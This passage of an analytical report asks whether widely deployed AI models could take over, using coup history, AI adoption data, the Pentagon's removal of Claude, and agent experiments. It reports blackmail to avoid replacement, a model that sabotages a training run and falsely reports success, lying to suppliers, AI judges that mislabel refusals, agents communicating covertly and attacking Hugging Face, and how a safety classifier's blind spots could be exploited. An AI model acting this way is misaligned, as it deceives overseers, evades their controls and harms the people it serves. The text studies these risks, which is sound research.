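Kokotajlo chose his three cases because they succeeded. He denies cherry-picking, arguing that they come from one small region and period, and that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. Before he had heard of Afonso, he also predicted that he would find a third example, but he was looking for another success. When someone at the talk asked about failures, he mentioned perhaps six to twelve expeditions that wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He thought there had probably been failed attempts on India too.

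The coup data are better because they include failures, but Albrecht and colleagues count only overt attempts. They leave out plots that the police break up in advance or that the plotters abandon. Measured from the first secret conversation, a plot's chance of success must therefore be lower than one half, and nobody knows how much lower. This matters for AI because a misaligned model's preparations might be the easiest part of its plan to detect.

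Human plotters also differ from copies of a model in ways that could help or hurt the copies. The conquistadors fought one another throughout, even having a civil war among Pizarro's men during the conquest of Peru. Kokotajlo concludes that AIs could win even while competing fiercely. Copies might quarrel less and predict one another better, which would make tacit coordination easier. But copies working in different organizations, such as a bank and a ministry, may never be in contact, so they could not sound each other out in private as military officers can before a coup.

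Taking over one state is much easier than taking over the world. A coup leader inherits tax offices, police and courts that already work, and most people go on obeying whoever controls these institutions. Someone trying to take over the world has no equivalent government to seize. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk, one commenter estimated that large premodern empires tended to stop growing at around 60 million people, and said that the Mongol empire, which reached about 110 million, split within a generation.

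Davidson and colleagues describe how a coup in one country could lead to control of the rest. The country would have to be the leader in AI, and its new rulers would use superintelligence to develop decisive weapons, outgrow every other economy or stop other states from building powerful AI. Rival states might sabotage the project before it got that far, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect. Expanding control beyond that country would also depend on superintelligence, so the scenario isn't evidence that a widely deployed model could take over the world without it.

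## How much access deployed models have

Coup plotters in high positions do much better than those in low ones. The equivalent of position for an AI model is the extent of its deployment, which official surveys, payment records and developers' own data from 2026 partly measure. The evidence is good on how many firms use AI and what coding agents do without asking permission, but much weaker on models' access to money.

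### How many firms use AI

Estimates for 2026 run from about a quarter of firms to nearly nine in ten, mainly because researchers asked different people about different things.

The US Census Bureau has the broadest sample. Every two weeks it sends a survey to 200,000 businesses, in rotation from a pool of 1.2 million, asking whether they used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. The figure rises to 32% when weighted by employment, because large firms use AI more. By late September the share of firms had reached 24.6%, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which relays the Bureau's data. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged six surveys up to early October and got 40.7%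 for firms with at least 250 employees and 21% to 24% for those with fewer than 50.

On 19 October the Bureau replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence or SI" in its questions to comply with an executive order. The new term covers the same chatbots and forecasting tools, not superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, but it may change how firms answer.

Other researchers get higher numbers, and *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares several of them. Ramp, which tracks what companies buy, found that 55.9% of the businesses in its sample paid for an AI product in September. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries, and nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI somewhere, but more than a third of the respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of firms used AI, based on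 a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) estimates that about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025.

The argument from reach depends less on these percentages than on how heavily each firm relies on AI. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported that it had had no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over three years. According to PYMNTS's *Corporate America's Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026), the top 1% of US businesses spent a median of $7,400 per employee on AI in July, more than 600 times as much as the typical company, which therefore spent about $12 per employee at most. A model could be used heavily in a few hundred highly automated firms and hardly at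 all in the rest, even though most of the rest count as users.

The footprint's growth rate is also unclear. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) puts companies' spending on deployed AI at $177 billion, over four times the market a year earlier, but Menlo is an investor in Anthropic. Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that AI spending in Ramp's data rose 1.65% in October. At that monthly rate, spending would grow about 22% in a year.

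These researchers all count firms, people or dollars, not instances. The closest proxy for the number of agents at work comes from software development. Anthropic studied some 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, by about 235,000 people. It reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, and that coding agents now work on over twice as large a proportion of GitHub projects as they did in late 2025. The Decoder, reporting on a separate Anthropic study, writes that agents "barely exist" in other kinds of work. So the instances that can take actions are mostly writing software.

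### Code: approval becomes a habit

Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In its older default mode, it asked the user to approve each action. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But users rejected 39% of the whole plans Claude presented, so they do object when a request merits thought.

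A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that approved certain commands in advance, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules let Claude run practically any program. People also loosen control with experience. In the study The Decoder reported, new users let Claude Code work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, the figure is above 40% for people who have used it at least 750 times.

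Anthropic also tested how well people check commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was an ordinary coding study, and swapped one permission request in each session for a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted this kind of rubber-stamping. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual, but they knew somebody was evaluating them.

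In August Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a classifier reviews each action, allows safe ones and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode goes back to asking the user for approval. In the experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic also found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the gap in the experiment is too large to dismiss for that reason.

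The classifier looks like a clear improvement for ordinary accidents, but against a misaligned model, which commands it misses matters more than its average performance. It missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught only six of those. If people's mistakes and the classifier's had been unrelated, the testers should have caught about 16. So people and the classifier seem to miss some of the same commands, and a person who reviews what the classifier has passed adds very little. The classifier also makes the same mistakes everywhere it is used, whereas mistakes vary from one programmer to another. A model that learned which commands the classifier misses could exploit this at every firm that relied on it.

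That would take some skill, and developers keep fixing weaknesses. Apollo Research spent two weeks attacking the classifier with synthetic examples. After Anthropic strengthened it, the classifier's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In August auto mode was still optional for large customers, whose administrators could set the default for the whole organisation or turn the mode off.

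### Who writes the code and who reads it

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to internal information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first report on AI risk. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents did significant engineering work at AI companies, and that where progress is easy to check, they complete projects that would take human experts days or weeks. METR doesn't give the share of code that AI wrote, but the kind of work it describes matters a good deal for Cotra's scenario, in which deployment in research helps the AIs most.

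Some firms have moved human review from single commands to finished work. At Adobe, agents build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries, and engineers review the changes at the end. The robotics company Nuro runs research agents overnight and reads the results in the morning. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Anthropic chose to advertise these customers, so they are probably more enthusiastic than most. Reviewing finished work may be a better use of people's attention, given how badly they reviewed single commands, but it happens after the agent has run its commands.

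When Anthropic's staff used auto mode, Claude tried in one long session to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (small units of a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have taken down hundreds of chips in the middle of training runs. Auto mode's classifier stopped it. Nothing suggests that Claude meant any harm, but a single instance doing routine work had enough access to do serious damage to an AI company's research.

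### Money: high use and little information about authority

The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), which uses Ramp's data, ranks finance and insurance just behind the information sector in paying for AI. This ranking counts a bank that pays for a chatbot to draft emails the same as a bank whose agents release payments or place trades. Ramp records what companies spend on AI, and the Census Bureau asks whether they use it, but neither records how much money an AI system can spend without approval. The figure of 10,000 payment agents in the earlier example is therefore still invented, and these data can't show whether the real number is 100 or a million.

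Agents can get some power over money through code. Somebody at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the company's cloud account. Auto mode caught the mismatch. An agent with that role could have rented servers at its employer's expense without formal authority to spend money. This resembles the access to servers that Karnofsky's AIs need. But it gives an agent much less power than control of a bank account would, because the money can only go to the cloud provider and the bill arrives at the end of the month.

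### Government and military work

The US military gives some of its AI very little access. Its general portal, GenAI.mil, first offered Google's Gemini, then added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent 2026), one official complained of being unable to build agents on the portal or connect it to an inbox, and of getting as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. Another official won't see staff who bring in work they haven't run through AI at least once. According to the same article, the portal's task force was teaching sailors to build agents in July, so the limits may not last and may already be gone in some places.

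Claude had a far more consequential job in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for sorting and analysing intelligence. In the 2026 war with Iran, Maven produced exact coordinates for missile strikes and ranked the targets by importance, according to Washington Post reporting summarised in Futurism's *Killer Claude*. Claude's formal role was advisory. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and the mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

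Whether a ranked list of targets is advice or a decision depends on how often officers change it. If they attack the first 20 targets in order, the model has made most of the choice, even though a person ordered every attack. Anthropic's testers approved more and more dangerous commands as their sessions went on, which gives some reason to worry. But officers choosing targets have very different training and much more at stake, so the 13.6% figure can't be assumed to apply to them.

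*Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in June civilian agencies were clamouring for new AI tools such as Anthropic's Mythos model, although the White House had tried to ban the company's products in February.

### Two companies lead, and many customers can pay both

Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) reports that Anthropic took the lead in Ramp's data in May 2026, with 41% against OpenAI's 39%. By October, more businesses paid for Anthropic than for any other provider Ramp tracks, and xAI's share was much smaller. The St. Louis Fed points out that the shares overlap because one business can pay several providers. If 41% and 39% are shares of all the businesses in the sample, at least 24% must have paid both companies, since no more than 55.9% paid for any AI even in September. Begeek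 adds that companies switch easily as performance and prices change.

These shares are only a rough guide to concentration. Ramp's figures leave out free tools, including Gemini, and AI features inside other software. They may also leave out some Claude customers, because firms can use Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic sells several models, so even an accurate company-wide figure would overstate the share of any one set of weights.

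National shares can also hide a monopoly in an important area. Until early 2026, Anthropic provided the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic held this monopoly before it led the wider market in Ramp's data. A monopoly on classified military work would be far more useful for a takeover than a large share of the country's marketing departments.

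### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

The Pentagon's subsequent attempt to remove Claude is the best available test of how hard it is to remove a widely used model. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its two prohibitions. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the military six months to do so (PBS, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its removal as soon as practical and within 180 days.

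Predictions of how long it would take the Pentagon to replace Claude varied widely. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* put the technical swap on a classified network at minutes, and retraining the people who relied on Claude at much longer. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran to an alternative, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Some users warned that the replacement could take 18 months, according to the title of Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026).

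The Pentagon took about seven months to stop using Claude. The Marine Corps had decided by 20 March not to use it in Maven, its project director told Rozouvan and Barton (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Claude, and that the Maven work had moved "months ago". By 5 October, about a month past the 180-day limit, the BBC was reporting that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude (carried by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the BBC's story, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

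ChatGPT and Grok took over much of the work. Michael said Maven's users liked the new ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Both men had good reasons to say the change went smoothly. Michael did admit that it was a mistake for the Pentagon to have been "solely reliant on one model".

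This case gives some support to the argument from reach. The military kept using a model in a war after declaring it a security risk, because it had no replacement ready. McNamee reports that Claude remained a key part of the Iran campaign while the Pentagon waited for one. A misaligned model in that position would have had months of warning and continued access to classified intelligence. It would also have had legal help from a company with a strong interest in keeping it installed, without having to plot to get it. Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions of dollars and went to court. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) reports that a judge in San Francisco blocked the government-wide ban in August, while an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion on 25 September.

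Even so, the institution where Claude was probably hardest to replace did remove it. The removal took seven months, but that was for an orderly change with no emergency. If officers had found Claude sending coordinates to Iran, they would presumably have cut it off the same day and accepted the disruption. The leverage a model gets from people depending on it therefore weakens when its misbehaviour becomes obvious, though it may hold while the evidence is ambiguous.

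The appeals court's majority cited the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. People's dependence on a model gives it another kind of leverage, because it can do damage by stopping, which requires no permission.

The Pentagon replaced Claude with other AI models rather than with people, so it became less dependent on one model but no less dependent on AI, as Kulveit and colleagues would expect. The new suppliers presumably accepted the "any lawful use" terms that Anthropic refused, so their models may have wider permissions than Claude had.

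### The domains compared

| Domain | Typical affordance | Who approves | How fast people can revoke access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Edit files, run commands, propose changes | Increasingly an automated classifier; at some firms, people review the finished work | An administrator can switch off auto mode with one setting; undoing earlier changes may take much longer |
| Money | Renting or deleting cloud servers; adoption surveys don't record authority to pay or trade | Not recorded in those surveys | Cancelling a login should be quick, but the Pentagon case is no guide to payment systems |
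| Military intelligence | Analyse data, list and rank targets | Officers, who may or may not change the list | About seven months for an orderly replacement across the Pentagon, less for Maven |
| Government office work | Answer questions and draft text | The official who asked for it | Quick for a chat portal with several models; slower if agents get into inboxes and files |

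## Experiments on agents with access and on copies working together

Adoption figures show how much access people have given AI models, but not how well the models would use it. Researchers have tested this by putting models in charge of a shop, a company's files or a training run. These experiments mostly concern planning and coordination.

### Running a real shop

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, 2025). The agent, nicknamed Claudius, lost money. Staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), none of the company's other agents made a meaningful profit, although staff regularly stepped in.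 The agents used their tools well and handled small tasks, but they planned badly over long periods and put pleasing customers ahead of making money.

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes a second phase in which Claudius did better. Anthropic switched it to Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, showed it what it had paid for each item, and gave it a web browser and a way to collect payment before ordering. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the shop opened branches in New York and London. One of the most useful changes was making Claudius research prices and delivery times before it answered a request. People still stacked the shelves, and Claudius had to check with a person before buying anything.

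Claudius still showed poor judgement when something unfamiliar came up. It was ready to fix a price in advance for a large amount of onions, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans such contracts. When someone reported thefts from the fridge, it tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, although this was below the minimum wage and it had no authority to hire anyone. During a vote on what to call a new AI manager, an employee claimed, with no evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for one name. Claudius accepted this, and after some further confusion it announced that an employee called Mihir was now the chief executive. The people running the project had to take back control.

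Singh's coup plotters also claim support that nobody has checked, and this tactic works on generals too. But an agent this easy to fool could lose any power it had to someone else who bluffed.

A later Andon Labs vending agent, Vendo, was harder to fool. When Fortune (2026) let its staff try it, Vendo rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead that named senior colleagues. It also refused when an employee asked it to terminate itself and hand control to a human. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs raised the possibility of a self-preservation instinct, but a shop agent has good reason not to let a customer shut it down. Vendo did lose track of several orders when dozens of requests arrived at once.

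### Simulated profits and real losses

Andon Labs also runs a simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, to compare many models on the same business. Each model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, and its score is its final bank balance. The model finds suppliers, haggles by email, sets prices, and deals with late deliveries, angry customers and some suppliers who try to cheat it. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so a model that loses track of what it is doing halfway through will do badly.

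The best score has risen quickly, by about $820 a month. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with an average of $15,515, while Grok 4.3, an older model, had finished with $35. But models with greater general ability don't always earn more. Claude Fable 5.1 earned $5,422, less than half as much as Claude Opus 5, although it was one of the two best models in a test of office work a month later.

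Claude Opus 5.5 made some of the money by lying. It paid one supplier $1.35 per soda, then told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and the competitor matched the false price. In another run, it multiplied its real prices by about 0.79 and presented the results as what its last distributor had charged. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in front of the model or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In both cases, the model used an ordinary business position dishonestly, which took no great intelligence.

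Real customers are harder to find than simulated ones. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google devise businesses and try to make a profit in the real world. In early December 2026, all 15 businesses on display were losing money, with a combined 12 sales and $2,742 in losses. New businesses often lose money at first, and some of these may recover, but so far they are unlike the copies in Karnofsky's scenario, which earn enough to rent more hardware. These results fit better with the objection that people and other AIs have already taken most of the easy opportunities.

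Models may do so much better with a vending machine because it comes with a location and passing customers. This partly supports the argument from reach, since a model placed inside a working business has customers it could not have attracted alone. But none of these agents used its position to gain anything its owner could not take away.

### Doing the work of a research group

In an October round of tests, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, had six models try 11 of its own staff's tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that Epoch sets for its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this doesn't mean AI can do 65% of the job, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every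 one of those pieces of work if an employee had submitted it.

The models did best on clearly defined tasks such as coding, and worst on tasks that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A takeover plan would contain many chances to make this kind of mistake, and an agent that mistakes its own error for a fact about the world will base its later plans on it.

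Newer models did better, but none of the six tested in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

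These results are consistent with METR's finding that agents can complete long projects where progress is easy to check. Progress on a plan to take power is harder to check, since the planner may not learn that a step has failed until someone tries to shut it down. It is uncertain how long this weakness will last. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

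### Agents that act against their users

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) tested whether 16 models would work against the fictional companies that deployed them. In the best-known scenario, a model working as an email assistant learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in stopping this behaviour in its own models.

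The follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), has four new scenarios. For three of them, the researchers ran each model 20 times and counted one kind of serious misconduct.

| Scenario | Misconduct counted | Highest rates | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research project | Secretly altering a training run | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11 of 20 | Kimi K2.6, 1 of 20; ten others, none |
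| Founder closing a startup | Tampering with company records | DeepSeek V4, 20 of 20; Grok 4.3, 19 of 20 | From none to 17 of 20 |
| Misleading safety claim at an AI company | Sending confidential information outside | Claude Opus 4.7, 3 of 20 | Six models, 1 of 20; six others, none |

In the research scenario, Gemini had supposedly spent two months as the main agent on a project at Google DeepMind. It objected to an experiment that it believed would stop a model from withdrawing consent to further training. The project lead overruled it and restricted its posting rights. In one run, Gemini reasoned that if it cancelled the job openly, people would just restart it. It found that the training program would load a file from a local folder without checking the file's contents, so it put a file of zeros there. The job ran for three hours and changed nothing, but Gemini reported that the job had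 finished successfully. It admitted what it had done only after the lead asked whether the run had used the approved files.

Gemini's plan was better than any of Claudius's. Gemini also already had permission to read the code and write to the folder, so it needed far less skill than an outsider would have. This supports the discount claim, that wide deployment lowers the ability a takeover needs. But the sabotage affected one run, and a few routine questions exposed it.

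Lynch and colleagues' safety-claim scenario comes closer to Karnofsky's idea of human allies. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 worked for a fictional safety team and found evidence that the company was about to overstate how well a new model resisted manipulation. Managers told it to drop the matter. After the system blocked its email to outside reviewers, Claude gave its evidence to a hesitant junior researcher, promised her every document if she acted, and helped her word an innocent-looking question to other companies. She posted it, so Claude had used a person to do something its own permissions ruled out. However, another AI played the researcher, so the case is weak evidence of how a frightened employee would respond.

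### What an artificial test can show about motive

The record-tampering rates are high mostly because the models obeyed the founder. He asked them to hide a $35,000 payment to himself, and many did. A model can do a lot of harm by helping a dishonest user, even if it isn't power-seeking.

Even where a model did act on its own, its reasons are hard to establish. Lynch and colleagues looked for failures and adjusted the scenarios against particular models, so their rates can't be used to rank companies or predict how often models would behave this way at work. Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Gemini said it suspected one in 12 of its 20 research runs, and secretly sabotaged the work in seven of those 12 and four of the other eight, a difference too small to mean much. In the 2025 study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the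 situation was real, and in under 7% of those where it wrote that it was a test. When researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, its blackmail rate on the original scenario rose from zero to about 7%.

An artificial setting is more useful for showing what a decision depends on, because researchers can change one fact, keep everything else the same and see whether the model acts differently. This can show that a consequence matters to the model in the test, but not that the model pursues the same aim across its other jobs, which a takeover would require.

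### Why shared weights might help copies coordinate

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Lewis Hammond and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways that groups of AI agents can go wrong. Agents with the same goals may fail to work together (miscoordination), agents with different goals may fight (conflict), and agents may cooperate when people don't want them to (collusion). A takeover by many instances needs collusion on a huge scale, with very little miscoordination or conflict.

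Shared weights could help copies coordinate, because each can use its own inclinations to predict what the others will do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that all instances must act on the same day, and each has a 90% chance of picking the most obvious one. Two instances will both pick it 81% of the time, but ten will all pick it only 35% of the time. If each has a 99% chance, ten will succeed about 90% of the time, which is barely enough for the cautious system described earlier, and 100 will succeed only 37% of the time. Large numbers of copies can therefore coordinate without messages only if each is extremely predictable.

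Different prompts, memories and tasks make copies less predictable. A copy that pays invoices may see the end of the month as the obvious day, while the ministry's copy may choose the day of an election. Their aims may differ too. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), defines misalignment as a property of a specific computation in a given context, rather than of a model as a whole. By that definition, the same weights could be misaligned at the bank and behave well at the ministry.

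Copies of a model can act differently even in the same situation. In the startup scenario, GPT-5.5 tampered with the records in 13 of 20 runs. In another run it refused to send the misleading notice to investors, and in another it warned them from the founder's laptop. If three copies in one conspiracy had acted in these three ways, the one that warned the investors would have exposed the one that tampered with the records.

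Repeated contact helps copies of a model coordinate. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli put 24 to 200 copies of a model in a group and repeatedly paired them at random. Each copy picked a name from a list and gained points if its partner picked the same one. The copies exchanged no other messages and saw only their own recent results, but the whole group settled on one name. A small group of copies that stuck to a different name could sometimes convert the rest. The copies did coordinate without a leader, but they learned to do so through many harmless failures, and instances planning a takeover couldn't practise in this way.

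Using different models reduces the correlation between errors but doesn't remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A bank that buys its checker from another company therefore still gets one that makes some of the same mistakes as the model it checks.

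### Judges that protect a refusal

The best evidence on related models covering for one another comes from the fourth of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios. AI companies often use one model to grade another's behaviour. The researchers collected 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an order to help with either political surveillance or experiments meant to distress AI systems. They then asked other models whether Sonnet had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct answer was always no. Each judge gave 90 answers under each set of instructions.

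In the main version, the researchers told the judges that a "no" would help train future models to stop refusing. Five Claude models then gave the wrong answer 62% to 86% of the time, compared with 1% to 14% for models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that a wrong answer would discourage refusals, Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74% to 3%. The transcripts were the same, so the expected effect on training must have influenced its answers.

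Sonnet 4.6 misjudged its own refusals 82% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, a different model from the same company, misjudged them 86% of the time. Similar training, without identical weights, seems to have been enough to produce these errors. But the researchers chose transcripts that involved Claude models' values, and other companies' models might protect refusals that reflect their own values.

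These results partly answer the objection that matching inclinations would only make copies take the same step. Two models acted on similar values in different jobs: one refused an order, and the other mislabelled the refusal, which protected it although the two never communicated. This still falls short of tacit coordination, since nothing suggests that the first model refused because it expected a friendly judge.

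Lynch and colleagues warn that a research agent might sabotage a training run it objects to, and that a judge with the same objection might then hide the sabotage. In their tests, no model family did both often. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged research most often, but it was wrong only 1% of the time as a judge. Claude judges were often wrong. Claude models often interfered openly, but they committed no secret sabotage in 100 runs.

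Developers can reduce the problem with fairly little effort. When the researchers defined following instructions more strictly, the Claude judges' error rates fell to between 7% and 23%, partly because many of them declined to answer. When the researchers instead added an official option to decline, the rates were between 4% and 27%. A judge from another developer would have helped more in this case. In another test, models had to carry out a whole audit before giving their verdict. Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong in all ten runs and GPT-5.4 in none.

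### Cartels among vending machines

Pricing experiments can show whether agents cooperate when each could gain by cheating. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had copies of GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms. Nobody told the copies to collude and they couldn't send messages, but their prices soon rose above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went. This tacit collusion is easier than a joint takeover, because each firm sees the other's prices and can respond in the next round.

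In the arena version of Andon Labs' simulation, several models run vending machines at one location and can email one another. Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, describes a July 2026 game between Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Each knew that its rivals were AIs but not which ones, because all three used human names. The models bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, but Sol immediately charged $2.14, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation but chose not to report it. When Opus cut its own price to $2.14, Sol complained to the management and demanded that Opus be punished.

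The cartel failed because a member could win most of the trade by undercutting the others by one cent. AIs plotting a takeover would face a similar temptation to betray each other if their developers rewarded the first to report the rest. The comparison is loose, because the AIs might have more to gain from staying loyal than a vending machine owner does.

A model's willingness to collude can also change from one version to the next. According to Andon Labs, Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its arena games. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part. It still lied to suppliers, so it hadn't simply become more honest. A conspiracy that needed years of preparation would have to survive many such updates, or its members would have to persuade each new version to join. However, these games mostly pitted different models against one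 another, and copies of one model might trust each other more.

### Copies in one team

When copies do work together openly, their similarity can be a weakness. In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic gave Claudius a manager called Seymour Cash, which ran on the same model and was supposed to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it denied them. It did not object to the illegal onion contract either. Some nights the two agents stopped discussing business and exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite Seymour's management.

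A third agent, which designed and ordered merchandise, was more useful because it had a separate job. Dividing the work also helped in a research system that Anthropic described in June 2025, where a lead agent split a question among several assistants. On the company's own test, the team scored 90% higher than a single agent. But it used far more computing power, and Anthropic found that such teams did poorly on tasks whose parts depended heavily on one another. Unlike a search for information, a takeover wouldn't divide neatly into separate pieces, because a failure in one place would change what the instances everywhere else had to do.

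Two tests in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report concern agents that interfere with one another or share their doubts. In one, agents shut down rival copies even though they had the same weights. A copy that would shut down another to finish its own task is a poor partner in a conspiracy, and it would endanger any plan that depended on every copy surviving until the right moment.

In the other test, agents shared a notebook, and doubts about a task spread through it until all of them refused to continue. This required no leader or secret plan. Refusing is also about the easiest thing for a group to do together, because every agent does the same thing and it doesn't much matter who stops first. The result is therefore more relevant to a sudden loss of service, like the one the appeals court feared in the Pentagon case, than to a seizure of power. A company can delete a notebook or stop agents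 from writing in it, but it may not know about every channel they have. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation communicated on an unauthorised message board.

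## The Hugging Face attack and the Binance theft of 2026

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to, and OpenAI had meant to keep each agent isolated from the others. OpenAI calls this the first known unauthorised attack by a group of AI agents. The agents found one another and kept cooperating for days, whereas in laboratory tests of coordination, researchers usually bring the copies of a model together.

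The fullest account of what the agents did is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety. Cotra wrote the Magma scenario described earlier.

### A test that many agents could not pass

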